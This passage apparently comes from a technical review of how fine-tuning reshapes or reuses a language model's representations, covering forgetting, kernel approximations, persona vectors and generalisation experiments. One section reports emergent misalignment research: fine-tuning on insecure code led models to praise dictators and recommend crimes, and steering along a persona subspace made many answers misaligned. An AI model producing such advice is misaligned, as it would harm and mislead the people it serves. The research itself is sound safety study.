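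The collapse occurs because questions of the same type have similar representations, so learning the new answers shifts them all in the same direction, towards B's half of the answers. The facts about A remain distinct from one another, but the network now scores answers from B's half above the correct ones. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between individual facts. Training reduces the shift again once the network has learned the new facts individually, because telling them apart depends on those differences. Subtracting the common shift from the outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

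In OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, old facts recovered when the new facts were random answers about invented people, but not when they concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. With the products, the common shift stays useful, so training never reverses it. Removing the single largest direction from each weight update still restored most of the lost facts. Palit and colleagues tested only one such model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

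### Reading older forgetting curves

A forgetting curve based on outputs cannot show by itself that a representation has restructured, because it combines a fast loss of access to information with a slower loss of the information itself, as *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* also found. A slow decline that retraining does not reverse is better evidence of restructuring than a steep drop in the first few hundred steps, which is weak evidence. CKA is not always conclusive, because it subtracts the average activity and so misses a shift shared by all inputs.

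Some apparent losses are even more superficial. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found models that replied with a number where the test required a letter, or that put the answer inside computer code.

The teacher-student results are more convincing because the input weights can be inspected directly, and the old unit's weight vector does change direction at intermediate overlap. But the old readout stays fixed, so the measured error may exaggerate how much information the student has lost. The image experiments also plot similarity against accuracy, which leaves open whether recoverable knowledge also declines most at intermediate similarity.

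### Estimating similarity for a real dataset

The first difficulty with a pretrained language model is deciding what to compare the new data with. Pretraining covers too much to treat as one task, and groups A and B show that training on the same data can leave one kind of knowledge intact and hide another. A practitioner could collect a few hundred examples of each ability worth protecting and score each set separately.

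The cheapest score is the trace overlap, which Ramasesh and colleagues used in their 2022 study. It needs only the model's representations of the old and new inputs:

S = Σ(a·b)² / √(Σ(a·a′)² × Σ(b·b′)²).

Here a and a′ run over the representations of the old inputs, b and b′ run over those of the new ones, and each sum covers all pairs. The score lies between 0 and 1. If all the old inputs share one representation and all the new ones share another at 45 degrees to it, S is 0.5. At 60 degrees, S is 0.25 while V would be 0.5, so values of S and V are not directly comparable. Any component shared by all inputs pushes S towards 1, so it is worth computing S for some unrelated text as a baseline.

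The trace overlap ignores the answers, so it would miss a case like the penguin. Comparing gradients takes the answers into account and shows whether weight changes that help with the new data would hurt an old example. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took the old questions whose gradients opposed the new training and ranked them into thirds by the strength of the conflict. Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 137 general-knowledge questions in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. The difference was smaller for medical questions, where it forgot 113 in the strongest third and 37 in the weakest.

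Researchers can also estimate which components of the model each task relies on, much as the Maslow's hammer study did with single units. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one task did more damage to another when the two relied on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components improved performance on the second task in every combination tested, though the improvement ranged from 2 to 84 per cent.

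These scores are better at ranking abilities by risk than at predicting how much a model will forget. A low trace overlap suggests that the new data will have little effect on an ability, and a high overlap with agreeing gradients suggests that the model can reuse its features. A middling overlap is the hardest to interpret, because nobody has established whether forgetting peaks at some level of overlap in language models, or where that peak lies. Opposing gradients more clearly indicate a risk to the model's answers, but they do not show whether its representations will change.

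## Forecasting from the first training step

Gradients computed before training can show a conflict between old and new data, and they also predict, to a first approximation, how every output of the model will change during fine-tuning. The approximation assumes that features stay fixed, so it should work best when fine-tuning only redirects the model. If its predictions are badly wrong, the features may have changed.

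### The linear approximation

Let f(x; θ) be one of the model's outputs for input x, where θ is the full list of weights and θ₀ is that list at the end of pretraining. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output would change with each weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

One step of gradient descent on a new example x′ moves the weights by −η · e(x′) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), where η and e(x′) are again the learning rate and the slope of the loss. Putting this into the first formula gives the change in the output for x:

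Δf(x) ≈ −η · K(x, x′) · e(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. Its formula is the one Ramasesh and colleagues used for forgetting, with gradients in place of features. The gradient acts as a very long list of features, one per weight. The linear approximation always uses the gradient at the pretrained weights, so the list for a given input never changes and training only adjusts how much each entry counts. This is fixed-feature, or lazy, learning. In rich learning, the gradients themselves change, so the K computed at the start no longer describes later steps.

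The two-weight network from the discussion of McClelland's simulations, y = b·a·x, shows how large the error can be. For x = x′ = 1, K is a² + b². When a starts at 0, small changes in b don't affect the output, so the linear approximation forecasts the step counts given earlier for a frozen b. If b starts at 1, it forecasts only somewhat too many steps, since K roughly doubles during training. If b starts at 0.01, it forecasts about 230,000 steps instead of 66, because K grows from 0.0001 to 1.8.

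A model's representation can change slightly even when its gradients stay nearly constant. In the toy case where a layer encodes A and B identically, the gradients for weights below that layer also depend on the original input, so they can still differ between A and B. The model could learn the distinction through small changes to those lower weights while every gradient stayed nearly constant. Fine-tuning that fits the linear approximation is therefore close to redirection, since no encoding moves far, but changing the readout alone might not have been enough.

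### How well it describes language models

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the approximation on RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per category, and worded each as a gap to fill. To classify a film review, they added "It was" followed by a gap, and compared the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible".

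For each task, they fine-tuned the model and separately fitted a classifier that used only the gradients at the pretrained weights. On 12 of the 14 tasks, this classifier consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's score. The table gives four results with 64 examples per category.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
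| What is a news article about? (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| What kind of answer does a question want? (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

A good score shows that the fixed gradients contain enough information for the task, but fine-tuning might still work in some other way. The researchers therefore put the fine-tuned weights into the linear formula to check whether the formula reproduced at least half of the improvement, and they measured how much K had changed. Eight tasks consistently passed both tests. The researchers chose generous thresholds by hand. The average relative change in K only had to be below 2, so its entries could almost triple.

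Malladi and colleagues suggest that the failures came from the wording of the prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and putting "Maybe" between the two sentences of an SNLI example made the text ungrammatical. When they dropped the fill-in-the-blank format and trained a new readout instead, fixed gradients fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points.

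They also proved that in very wide networks, fine-tuning follows the linear approximation if the pretrained model can already do the task almost perfectly in the chosen wording. This suggests a check that needs no training. If two pretrained models differ only in width, the wider one should have smaller initial error signals on the new data. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for the linear approximation to hold.

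Initial performance was a less reliable guide in the experiments. The pretrained model was close to chance on two tasks that fixed gradients could solve, but well above chance on SNLI, where fixed gradients did badly. Training settings also mattered. Fixed gradients were enough for AG News, but fine-tuning with Adam did not follow the linear approximation there, probably because the best learning rate was too large for it to hold. The same data can therefore lead to lazy or richer learning, depending on the learning rate.

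*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that K stays stable when fine-tuning starts from a pretrained transformer decoder, the design behind most language models, provided the decoder is wide enough. Real models are not always wide enough, or trained gently enough, for this to hold. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear behaviour does not always appear. Its method encourages that behaviour by pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values. The linear approximation also fails in the grammar experiments of *Two Timescales of Forgetting*.

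*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that K changed during fine-tuning but kept nearly the same direction. The table of its values for all pairs of inputs kept a cosine similarity close to 1 with the original. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing features. However, cosine similarity ignores size. In the two-weight network, K can grow 18,000-fold while this similarity stays at exactly 1, and the forecast of 230,000 steps is still useless. A stable direction is better evidence about which data will help than about how far training will go. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly warns that linearised networks often overestimate how many examples a network needs because they miss feature learning.

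### A first-step forecast of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a useful test because the change in behaviour goes far beyond the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

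Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked how much of this shift the first gradient could predict. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Nadaf collected 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to the training data, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length. The margin Mᵢ is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, so it rises as the misaligned answer becomes relatively more likely. The first-step reading for pair i is

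Rᵢ = ∇Mᵢ(θ₀)·u, where u = −sign(∇L(θ₀)).

Here L is the loss on the new dataset, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, because Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount. The reading is the linear approximation applied to the margin, and it requires no training.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model three times on insecure code and three times on the educational version. For insecure code, the correlation between the first-step reading and the actual movement of the margin, across 75 groups of related questions, was 0.80 at step 20 and 0.79 at step 375, and never fell below 0.785 in between. The reading therefore accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation between groups. For the educational version, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.78.

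Forecasting this far ahead is less impressive than it sounds. With insecure code, the average margin had risen by 37.4 nats at step 20 and by only 39.5 at step 375, so a forecast that was right by step 20 had little opportunity to fail later.

The correlation also measures how well the method predicts which questions move, which doesn't establish that it can tell datasets apart. The reading from one dataset predicted movement under the other nearly as well as the other's own reading did, and the educational version raised the average margin by 35.0 nats. The first step on harmless chat data was slightly better aligned with the margin's gradient than the first step on insecure code, with a cosine of 0.024 against 0.019. To isolate the effect of intent, Nadaf compared the two code datasets question by question. The reading was higher for insecure code in 69 per cent of the groups, by an average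 of about 7 per cent of the level the two datasets shared. Anyone using the method to choose between datasets would have to rely on that small difference, not on the correlation of 0.79.

The first step predicted shifts in the probabilities of fixed answers, but the difference between the insecure and educational runs did not carry over to the answers the models wrote. After training, a judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers as misaligned in the insecure runs and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent in the educational ones, the reverse of the expected order.

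### What fine-tuning recruited

Nadaf's other experiments give stronger evidence that the model already had the features involved. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing its writer as reckless and harmful, and once after one describing the writer as careful and helpful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activity came from the instruction. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept four directions for each domain in a 5,120-dimensional space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random sets.

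These directions form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace. In a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice, 27.7 per cent of answers were broadly misaligned. Removing the subspace from the activity at three layers throughout training reduced that share to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace's main direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, and nearly all of them were coherent.

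The last result is the best evidence of redirection. It works like the swap test because it shows that the original model's later layers could already turn this direction into misaligned answers, so fine-tuning only had to make ordinary questions activate it. That does change how the model encodes those questions, but it moves them along an existing direction, much as McClelland's trout moved to where the other fish already were.

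The removal experiment is harder to interpret because the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow bad advice. The intervention may have stopped it from representing a reckless speaker at all. Removing the subspace from the finished model reduced misalignment by about a third. That model may have had other ways to produce the same behaviour, or removal may work less well after training.

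The subspace's origin is also unclear. Nadaf extracted it from an instruction-tuned model, so either pretraining or instruction tuning could have created it. It partly overlaps with the direction that Anthropic's *assistant axis* research links to assistant-like behaviour, but the removal experiment gave the same result when Nadaf excluded the overlap. All the experiments used one model, and Nadaf cites other work in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in open models.

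### Scoring data with persona vectors

A forecast that takes less compute uses such directions without calculating any gradients. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, generates responses with and without the trait, and subtracts the average activity of the second group from that of the first.

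The resulting vector v offers a way to score a dataset before training. For each prompt x, one compares the activity h for the dataset's response y with the activity for the model's own response y₀:

score = average of (h(x, y) − h(x, y₀))·v / ‖v‖.

A positive score means the dataset's responses lie further towards the trait than the model's own. Subtracting the model's own response matters because a prompt can activate a trait direction by itself. The subtraction could also help distinguish the two code datasets. If a user asks for insecure code for a course, the model's own answer would probably contain insecure code too, so the score should be low. If the user asks for ordinary code, the model's own answer should be safer than the dataset's, so the score should be higher.

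The score covers only the traits someone has thought to measure. Earlier work covered only a handful, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the list to 53. The vectors may also be least reliable in the cases that matter most. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on its persona, so a vector extracted from the default assistant may score data written in another voice wrongly. According to Nadaf, when Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction during training, the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

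A high score is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a low score is of safety. A high score suggests that training on the data will use a feature the model already has. Persona vectors come from the model's existing activity, so they cannot show that a dataset requires a new feature.

### A network in which features can grow

Anguita and colleagues studied a network simple enough that they could calculate when fine-tuning will reuse old features and when it will learn new ones. Each input feature has its own channel, with a hidden weight followed by a readout weight. The product of these weights is the feature's coefficient, and the output is the sum of all features, each multiplied by its coefficient. Each channel also has a positive and a negative copy, so that coefficients can start at zero. In the main examples, the pretraining task uses a tenth of the features, each with a coefficient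 of 3.16 or −3.16. Fine-tuning keeps the hidden weights from pretraining, resets the readout weights and continues until the network fits the new examples exactly.

If there are fewer examples than features, many sets of coefficients fit. Anguita and colleagues proved that training ends at the set with the smallest total penalty. For a feature with new coefficient z, the penalty is

q(z) = (s/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/s²) + (2z/s) · arcsinh(2z/s)],

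where s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (p/c)²)) + γ².

This penalty comes from gradient descent and the starting weights, not from a term added to the loss. Here p is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and γ is the size of the readout weights after the reset. λ ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the hidden weights started out larger than the readout weights. A larger s lowers the penalty on using a feature, and s grows with the feature's strength in pretraining.

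When c = 0.001, λ = 0, γ = 0 and z = 1, a feature that pretraining used has p = 3.16 and s = 6.33. Then 2z/s is 0.316 and its arcsinh is 0.311, so the penalty is 1.58 × (1 − 1.049 + 0.098), or about 0.08. An unused feature has p = 0 and s = 0.004, so 2z/s is 500, its arcsinh is 6.91, and the penalty is 0.001 × (1 − 500 + 3,454), or about 2.95.

| New coefficient | Penalty on a used feature | Penalty on an unused feature |
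|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 14.6 |

At a coefficient of 1, the penalty on one unused feature is about equal to the total penalty on 38 used ones. If one unused feature and a combination of 37 used ones both fit the new examples, all with coefficients of 1, training will end at the combination. But the penalty only matters when choosing between solutions that fit. Once there are enough examples to rule out every combination of used features, the network learns the unused one, however large its penalty. A forecast therefore has to account for the number of examples as well as their content, since some combination of used features is more likely to fit a small dataset.

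Small starting weights seem to have the opposite effect in Boursier and Flammarion's proof, where a spare unit with tiny weights is the one that turns towards the missing feature. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes there are enough examples to identify that feature.

### Reuse against selectivity

The table also shows that splitting a coefficient across several features reduces the penalty by a larger proportion when those features are already used. Splitting a coefficient of 1 evenly over four used features cuts the total penalty to a quarter, from 0.08 to 0.02, but splitting it over four unused features cuts it only from 2.95 to about 2.3. Training therefore tends to spread small coefficients over many used features, but the pressure to do so is much weaker for unused ones.

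Anguita and colleagues describe this with two numbers. The first, which they call the ℓ-order, is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the new coefficient rises by 1 per cent. It ranges from 1, which favours using a few features, to 2, which favours spreading the work across many. The second is the percentage change in the penalty when the feature's pretraining strength rises by 1 per cent. It ranges from 0, where pretraining makes no difference, to −1, where doubling that strength halves the penalty. They proved that the two numbers always add up to at least 1. Reuse is strongest at −1, which requires an ℓ-order of 2, so a network cannot favour pretrained features as strongly as possible and also be as selective as possible among them. For the used feature in the worked example, the numbers are 1.98 and −0.98.

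Extreme starting weights lead to three limiting regimes, and a fourth lies between them.

| Regime | Starting weights | Penalty roughly proportional to | Best when the new task uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | \|z\| | a few features new to the network |
| II. Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | z²/\|p\| | the same features as pretraining |
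| III. Lazy, independent of pretraining | c or γ very large | z² | none of the three kinds of task compared |
| IV. Rich, dependent on pretraining | small c and γ, intermediate λ | something between \|z\| and z²/\|p\| | a small subset of the old features |

The worked example is close to regime II. Changing λ to −0.99 moves it into regime IV. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 is then 1.59 on a used feature and 5.26 on an unused one, so the ratio between them falls from 38 to 3.3. The ℓ-order for the used feature falls to 1.3, which makes training more selective among the old features. Regime III is the one to avoid, because fine-tuning there treats the features left by pretraining no differently from unused ones.

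These recommendations assume that the model learned its pretraining task perfectly. If it had too little pretraining data, a negative λ can help even when the new task uses exactly the same features, because fine-tuning can then correct their strengths. *Optimal Representation Size* found a related effect for frozen features with a trained readout. Keeping very few features worked best with plenty of pretraining data and few labelled examples, but keeping more worked better when pretraining data was limited.

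### From the simple network to a transformer

Some of this cannot carry over to a transformer. Each feature in the simple network has its own channel, so it can grow or shrink but never rotate towards another. Learning a new feature therefore cannot blur an old one, and the simple network leaves out the kind of restructuring that is most damaging in Masip and colleagues' account. It can help predict whether fine-tuning will add a feature, but not how the new feature will affect the others.

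The settings do not translate directly to language models either. Fine-tuning usually keeps the existing output layer, so the process does not start from zero output and γ has no clear counterpart. c and λ are set before pretraining, so a practitioner who downloads a finished model cannot change them. A single λ cannot describe the relative scales of a transformer's many layers. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent and a perfect fit to the training data, while developers commonly use Adam and stop before reaching a perfect fit.

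Anguita and colleagues also tested their predictions on the image network described earlier, using 50 random choices of the two categories kept for fine-tuning. Scaling down the earlier layers before pretraining improved accuracy on new images, though the improvement did not grow steadily with more scaling. Scaling up all the weights made accuracy worse. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped at intermediate numbers of examples. Their transformer experiments covered only modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

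*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives error bounds for transformers whose weights stay close to their starting values, but states that there is still no full account of feature learning in networks with several attention layers. For language models, the penalty formula is therefore most useful for qualitative predictions. When several features could fit the data, the model should rely on those that are already strong, and smaller datasets should leave more features that fit.

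### Limits on any forecast made beforehand

Even a complete theory would leave some uncertainty, because two fine-tuning runs on the same data can end differently. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, study how well anyone could predict a model's final score from the data, the pretrained model and the first n steps of training. They split the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

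error(n) = floor + V(n).

The floor is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the whole run. V(n) is the extra uncertainty from having seen only n steps, including the effects of random choices such as the order of the examples. Under certain conditions, V(n) has been shown to eventually shrink no faster than a constant times n^(−α), where α depends on the task and the training method. If V(n) follows this curve, halving it takes twice as many steps when α is 1 and 16 times as many when α is 0.25.

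They estimated these curves by running 1,500 short fine-tuning runs per task at each of several lengths, and sorted the tasks into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Value of a short trial run |
|---|---|---|
| Static-sufficient | sentiment classification (SST-2) | low, because the data and model already determine most of the result |
| Dynamic-critical | school mathematics problems (GSM8K), complex code generation | high, but the run has to be fairly long |
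| Noise-dominant | tasks with unreliable labels | low, because the floor is high |

SST-2 is also a task on which Malladi and colleagues' linear approximation worked very well. We would expect this if the starting gradients determine most of the outcome, but a single task shared by two studies is weak evidence.

The bound on V(n) applies late in training, once the process has settled down, so we can infer little from it about what the first 20 steps can reveal. The floor is also hard to interpret. Luo, Wang and Tang attribute it partly to a mismatch between model and data, but a mismatch could make the score low without making it uncertain. After a full run the final weights are known, so only noise in the evaluation should remain. Luo, Wang and Tang also warn that a task may change groups under different training settings or with another model.

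Their framework concerns scores, but the same split applies to any measured outcome, including how far a representation moves. Suppose half the runs on a dataset end with a CKA of 0.9 and the other half with 0.5, depending only on the random seed. The forecast with the smallest squared error is 0.7, which is wrong by 0.2 every time. No analysis of the data and pretrained weights could do better, because both are identical in all the runs.

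A practitioner can estimate this limit by fine-tuning a few copies of the model with different seeds and comparing their representations. They can also use short runs to check the linear approximation directly, by comparing the output changes it predicts with the actual changes. Close agreement over the first few dozen steps would suggest that features have hardly moved so far. None of these studies tested whether this early agreement also predicts how far features will have moved by the end of training.

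## Whether the pretrained model already encodes what the task needs

The same dataset can affect models differently, because fine-tuning can reuse only what a model already encodes. In one experiment from late 2026, a probe of the pretrained model predicted which new facts would generalise after fine-tuning. In another from the same period, 278 models with the same pretraining data responded very differently to the same new task. Both experiments mainly measured generalisation, which is easier to observe than restructuring but is only a partial indicator of it.

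### From Paris to crab

A model may be able to recall that Paris is in Europe without being able to use that fact when it learns something new. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) call a fact "active" if new learning can build on it and "inert" if the model can only recall it.

They tested the difference with invented relations. They took a relation the model had learned in pretraining, such as the continent of each place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so that Europe became crab and Asia became zebra. They then fine-tuned all the model's weights on text that gave the animals for some of the places. The text presented the animals as emblems in a made-up novel and never mentioned continents. The test was whether a model trained on the fact that the emblem of Paris is a crab would also answer crab for Munich. It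 could do so reliably only by using what it had learned in pretraining.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze scored how easily a linear probe could read the original answers. They ran prompts such as "Paris is located in" through the model and recorded its activity at the end of the word "Paris". The model reads from left to right, so this activity shows what it encodes about Paris before it reaches the words about location. They kept only the 16 directions along which the recordings varied most, rescaled them to equal variance and fitted the probe, a linear classifier, to predict the continent. They did this ten times, each time testing on a different tenth of the places and using only the rest to fit the probe and choose the layer. The score is the accuracy averaged over continents, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They calculated it without the places used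 to test the fine-tuned model.

The experiment covered eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 relations, such as company headquarters and town populations. Every model learned all the facts it was trained on, whether or not it could extend them to new subjects. The table gives the range of correlations with generalisation across the models.

| Predictor | Correlation with generalisation |
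|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Recall is the pretrained model's accuracy when it completes "Paris is located in" by choosing among the continents. The other three controls are the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. Mehri and Schütze retested only one model with labels from 13 other categories, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

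### Why recall predicts less

Suppose one model encodes Paris and Munich as (1, 0), and Tokyo and Osaka as (0, 1). Another model has a separate unit for each city, so Paris is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Munich is (0, 1, 0, 0). A readout can give the right continent for all four cities in both models, although it needs a separate weight for each city in the second. Fine-tuning then trains the readout to answer "crab" for Paris. The effect on another city is proportional to the dot product of the two cities' encodings, according to the formula that Ramasesh and colleagues used for forgetting. The dot product for Paris and Munich is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, so only the first model also learns to answer "crab" for Munich.

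The probe score separates the two models because the probe is always scored on cities it was not fitted to. A probe fitted to Paris and Tokyo classifies Munich correctly in the first model and can only guess in the second. A real model might also compute the continent only after the words "is located in", in which case a prompt about emblems would never trigger that step. Mehri and Schütze did not trace how their models recalled facts, so these mechanisms are only possibilities. They do report that recall predicts generalisation mostly because well-recalled relations also tend to be linearly readable.

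The models' mistakes support the same conclusion. If a model answers zebra for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze checked 37,571 such mistakes against several possible explanations. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5 per cent of them, compared with 8.8 per cent when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its mistakes. The pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent after shuffling. Most mistakes therefore had some other cause, but the probe explained more of them than the pretrained model's own answers did.

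Part of the high correlation follows from the design. Renaming Europe to crab makes no difference to a linear probe, so the score is close to the accuracy a linear readout on frozen features would reach on the new relation. The full fine-tuning result is more informative, because training could change every weight and the models still generalised well on largely the same relations. We would expect this if fine-tuning mostly redirected existing features. But Mehri and Schütze did not compare representations before and after training, so the models may have changed a good deal while memorising the facts that did not generalise.

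### The same data, 278 models

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) kept the data the same and varied the model. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, using a setup from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). A typical statement gives the distance between two numbered cities. The models never saw the cities' coordinates and had to infer a map from the statements. The models differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the order of the data.

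Fine-tuning then taught the models to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training questions, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups, so a model needed to place both on a common map. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10.

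The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5 per cent band, but their scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and another 216 scored no more than 0.205, about the best that models without a common map can do. The median model scored 0.89 on new questions of the trained kind, so accuracy on those questions was little help in predicting the low scores on mixed questions.

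The fine-tuning seed mattered less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, differences between the pretrained models explained 74 per cent of the variance in generalisation. They also retrained ten models with one another's starting weights and data orders. A model's original score predicted neither how well its starting weights did with other data orders nor how well its data order did with other starting weights, so a good result seems to depend on the combination of the two.

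### Supplying a better representation

To test whether the encoding was responsible, Yang and Park first gave models the true map in a separate version of the experiment. They converted each city's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers and added it to the model's activity whenever the city appeared, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Generalisation rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when the coordinates were shuffled among the cities, so the benefit came from the correct geometry and not from a consistent label for each city. The models took the map directly from the added numbers and failed without them. The experiment shows that a correct map is sufficient for the task, but it did not test how a model could learn one.

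In the second intervention, which they call representation distillation, Yang and Park copied the representation of one of the best models into a poor one. They continued the poor model's pretraining while pulling its layer-5 activity towards the good model's, and did the same during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the poor model to match the good model's output probabilities, which copies its behaviour. The last column of the table is for a model whose pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

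| | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 | Model with two separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| After copying behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| After copying the representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying behaviour brought the models' outputs closer together, but in the first two cases the models had agreed on 81 per cent of next tokens even before the copying. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers before fine-tuning but differ greatly in what they can learn from it.

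Ordinary fine-tuning apparently also damaged the copied representation, which would have helped with the task. When Yang and Park stopped the pull before fine-tuning, the two poor models ended at only 0.13 and 0.10.

Fine-tuning did not join the separate maps either. After pretraining, Yang and Park trained such models on the missing statements relating the two groups. The two maps blurred into each other, but none of 25 runs generalised. A dataset can therefore restructure a model's representations without producing the structure the task needs. Boursier and Flammarion prove that fine-tuning cleanly adds a feature in an easier case, where pretraining has supplied every other feature.

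### Models with poor encodings reshape them

Learning to calculate angles should not require a model to change how it encodes the cities' locations, because those locations are fixed. Yet models that encoded them poorly still learned the training questions. Yang and Park suggest that these models reshaped their encodings until they could answer those questions correctly, which did not help with the mixed questions.

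The first evidence is that models whose weights changed less tended to generalise better. Across 276 models, the correlation between total weight change and generalisation was −0.40. It was −0.30 among models that fully fitted the training questions, so models that failed to learn don't fully explain the pattern. Models that generalised well changed 5 to 15 per cent less than typical ones in the word embeddings and the first five layers. The last layer and the output weights changed by similar amounts whether a model generalised well or badly.

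This is weak evidence by itself. A correlation of −0.40 accounts for 16 per cent of the variance, and weight change is a poor measure of how much a representation has changed. A stronger test is to make reshaping difficult and see which models can still learn. Yang and Park did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

Here h(x) is the model's layer-5 activity for input x, h₀(x) is the activity of an earlier copy of the same model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the method representation regularisation. In the main version, they replaced the earlier copy at regular intervals, so the penalty slowed change without setting a limit on it.

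With the penalty, accuracy on new questions of the trained kind varied more between models, from 0.10 to 0.86. Models with poor maps could no longer fit the task, while those with good maps learned it and generalised. The correlation between this accuracy and generalisation rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Failure to learn under the penalty is therefore a useful sign that a model would have to restructure its representations to learn the task. The sign is imperfect because the penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as rotating all the features together.

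The penalty's strength also needs tuning. In a version that always compared the model with its pretrained state, a strong penalty lowered the final scores of two good models. A well-chosen penalty of this kind cut one good model's error on its old distance task from 435 to 183 map units, but three weaker models forgot as much as before.

Yang and Park report finding no single function of the pretrained representation that predicts how well a model will fine-tune. They tried several geometric scores, including the participation ratio and how well a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates, but none had a correlation with generalisation stronger than 0.16 in either direction.

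### A partial replication in language models

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the Pythia language models, whose developers have released ten versions of each size with different seeds. Fine-tuning taught the models which city each invented person lives in and which country each city is in. Yang and Park then tested whether the models could name a person's country when that person's two facts had never been combined in training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten versions with 160 million parameters scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and those with 410 million scored between 0.30 and 0.54.

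Copying layer 10 of a strong 160-million-parameter version into the weakest one raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40, while the penalty alone raised it only to 0.26. At the larger size, copying layer 20 or 22 of 24 raised one weak version's score from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another's from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Copying from earlier layers added little or nothing beyond the effect of the penalty, and copying behaviour again left the scores close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

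A version with a good encoding can also score poorly after ordinary fine-tuning. One of the two larger versions used as a source for copying scored 0.48 with the penalty but only 0.30 without it, no better than the weakest version. The replication is partial because Yang and Park did not report whether the Pythia versions that generalised best also changed least.

### Midtraining and later change

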